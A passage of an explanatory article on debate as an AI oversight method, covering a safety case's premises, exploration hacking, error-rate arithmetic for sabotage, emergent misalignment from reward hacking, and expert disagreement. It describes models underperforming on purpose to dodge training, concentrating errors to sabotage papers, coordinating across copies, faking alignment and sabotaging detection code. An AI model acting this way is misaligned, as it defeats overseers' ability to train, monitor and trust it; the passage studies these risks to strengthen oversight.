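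Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first of those conditions, and the safety case relies on prover–estimator debate to deal with them. That protocol needs stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues say it would give no answer to questions that lack them, which would be safe but not useful.

Even the full imaginary procedure could reach false conclusions. Suppose a debater argues in one subclaim that a training method is "safe" because it never crashes, then uses "safe" in another to mean that the method produces no harmful behaviour. People who judge only one subclaim at a time may accept both and miss the change of meaning. An opponent who could question the debater about both subclaims might expose the change, but prover–estimator debate does not include such questioning. Correct judgements based on research taste may also fail to convince a judge. An experienced researcher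 may correctly expect an experiment to fail after seeing hundreds like it, yet have no step-by-step argument to offer.

Systematic mistakes in human judgement are another problem. Developers could measure these mistakes in trial debates on mathematics, though the results may not carry over to questions with no known answer. People are also too slow to judge the training debates themselves, so training would use a model that imitates them, and its decisions could differ from theirs.

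Existing experiments suggest that developers should measure these errors after the debaters have trained. Zhou's frozen judge accepted far more wrong answers once a policy had trained against it. DeepMind's judge stayed accurate for longer with a critic, but only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques, a restriction the theorems do not include. Any claim that the reward is accurate therefore depends partly on an assumption about which tricks the debaters will fail to discover.

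### Does training converge?

Buhl and colleagues break this premise into three parts. A good strategy has to exist for models of realistic size, training has to converge, and the strategies it converges to have to be close to the best available for both players.

A proof about the protocol could establish the first part, and developers can see from the reward curve whether training has settled. The last part is much harder to establish. A program can efficiently find the equilibrium of some games small enough to write out as a table of moves and payoffs, but Buhl and colleagues call this weak evidence because a language model's strategies don't fit in such a table. Training might also stop at a point where no small change helps either player but a large change would.

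In DeepMind's experiment, Alice's accuracy levelled off below the answer-key ceiling. Training may have reached an equilibrium of the game that rewards some wrong answers, or it may have stopped before reaching equilibrium. The first problem calls for a better game and the second for better training, but the reward curve is flat in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell which they need.

### Does the model explore?

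A model could also hold back on purpose, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so a model that never uses a good counterargument in training will never receive a reward for it.

A model could keep training from reinforcing a winning strategy by using it very rarely. If the model uses the strategy once in every 100 attempts, it will appear about 1,000 times in 100,000 attempts, and training can reinforce it. If the model lowers the rate to one in a million, there is a 90% chance that the strategy will never appear in those 100,000 attempts.

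Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing much reward. They see this as easier than proving that a model isn't scheming, because reward is a defined quantity and scheming is hard to define. One idea is to sample many answers from a weaker, trusted model. If its best answers earn more reward than the strong model's usual answers, the strong model may be holding back. But this test sets only a minimum standard, because it can't reveal strategies that the weaker model would never find.

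Another idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. A sharp fall in her reward would mean she had left a weakness she could have fixed. But the test depends on Bob making a real effort, and if he shares Alice's parameters, he may hold back for the same reasons as Alice. Other proposals use interpretability methods to find signs of unexplored strategies inside the model, but these methods don't yet work reliably for this purpose.

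Early tests suggest that training removes deliberate underperformance more slowly when the judge is weak. Exploration also depends on the accuracy of the reward, since a model that searches more thoroughly against a bad judge will find more ways to fool it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap in their argument.

### Are single errors harmless?

The fourth premise allows the agent to make mistakes as long as no small number of them can do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with an aligned system, might grow no faster than

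ρk√T + ρεT

ignoring constant factors. Here ρ is the most harm that any one decision can do, k is the number of decisions between training updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is the error rate that remains after training. The first term covers mistakes made while the model adapts to new situations, and the second covers the mistakes that training never removes. With an error rate of 0.1%, a million decisions would include about 1,000 lasting errors. That may be acceptable if the worst error wastes an afternoon, but not if a single one could let the model escape.

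The risk of sabotage depends on how many bad actions a false paper requires. Suppose it takes 10, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run. If errors are independent and occur in 0.1% of actions, the agent would make 10 or more in about one run in nine million. At an error rate of 1%, it would do so in 54% of runs. The safety case therefore needs a precise estimate of the error rate, because showing that the rate is low may not be enough.

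A model that intended to do harm wouldn't spread its errors evenly. Over 100 such runs, an average rate of 0.1% allows 100 bad actions, enough to sabotage 10 papers if the model concentrates them. The limit has to hold within each run to prevent this. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do.

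The developers also check the finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every debate. This check could still miss statements that are each true but misleading together.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only low-stakes work. When a single action could be disastrous, retraining after a mistake comes too late, and a model might behave well in every debate until it has the chance to take such an action. They suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes one, but some remaining errors could still do harm. The low-stakes version could still be valuable if it let developers use early superhuman models to work on alignment for later ones.

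### A narrower argument from reward hacking

Google DeepMind's researchers offer a less ambitious reason to want an accurate reward. A judge's mistakes reward bad behaviour, and a model that learns to exploit those mistakes may become misaligned in other ways. If debate reduces the mistakes, it should also reduce the misalignment they cause. The argument doesn't require training to reach an equilibrium or developers to rule out every hidden strategy.

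The main evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

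Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating was an effective remedy. So was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learns about itself from cheating, not just on how often it cheats.

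This second remedy makes the case for debate less clear-cut, because developers may be able to prevent the wider misalignment without fixing the judge. If a critic like Bob learns to bluff, telling him that bluffing is a permitted part of the game might also stop the habit from spreading, though MacDiarmid and colleagues studied coding shortcuts, not debate.

It is also unclear how many mistakes debate would have to remove. If misalignment grows in proportion to the number of rewarded hacks, halving them should help. But training makes a successful hack more common, so a few mistakes may be enough for hacking to take over eventually, in which case a better judge would only delay the problem. Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking and accuracy, so we can't tell from their experiment whether debate reduces misalignment outside the game.

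### Does a good reward produce good aims?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of mainstream alignment plans, and Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by stating beliefs and using the height of a raised hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman systems, and Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed how Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, might make a difference, before turning to scalable oversight.

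Yudkowsky had already objected to relying on a good reward in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he argued that training a model on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective, especially in situations unlike its training. He compared training to natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants. People still don't explicitly try to maximise their number of descendants, and many use contraception. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for true answers might come to value something that merely accompanied them in training, such as approval or access to resources.

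This objection applies even if the judge never makes a mistake. A model whose goal is honesty and a model that gives honest answers to avoid retraining can receive exactly the same rewards. Better judging can't distinguish between them until their behaviour differs.

The safety case by Buhl, Irving and colleagues answers part of this objection because it does not rely on the model's aims. They assume that every remaining error could be as harmful as the agent can make it, then try to limit what the agent could achieve with so few errors. They also keep training the model during deployment, so the reward discourages any behaviour arising from its aims that debate can detect. This is a reasonable reply for low-stakes work, provided that the error rate is low and the data centre keeps the agent contained.

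They also argue, more hopefully, that a proven limit on errors would be some evidence that the model shares its developers' intentions, or at least isn't severely misaligned. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution is a reason to doubt this. A model waiting for a better opportunity could have a very low error rate in the meantime, so the limit is little evidence of what it would do when the stakes are high.

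Yudkowsky also argued in his essay that setting AI systems against each other would stop working once they were capable enough to coordinate by reasoning about one another. Constant-sum rewards give Alice and Bob opposing interests within a debate, but two copies of a model could care more about a shared goal outside the debate than about winning. DeepMind's researchers hope that early debate training could prevent this. Whether it could depends on when misaligned aims first appear, which none of the debate experiments has measured.

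Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he is still cautious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies might combine several alignment methods and that this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Once models exceed human ability, he expects that people will no longer be able to tell whether the models' work is good, and that models will increasingly shape the feedback used to train their successors. He said slowing development would be hard, though an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough.

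Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate in 2018, is similarly cautious. According to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves as they become more capable. But people would have to judge whether that solution works, and a model that had learned to write convincing but wrong answers could mislead them with its alignment proposal too.
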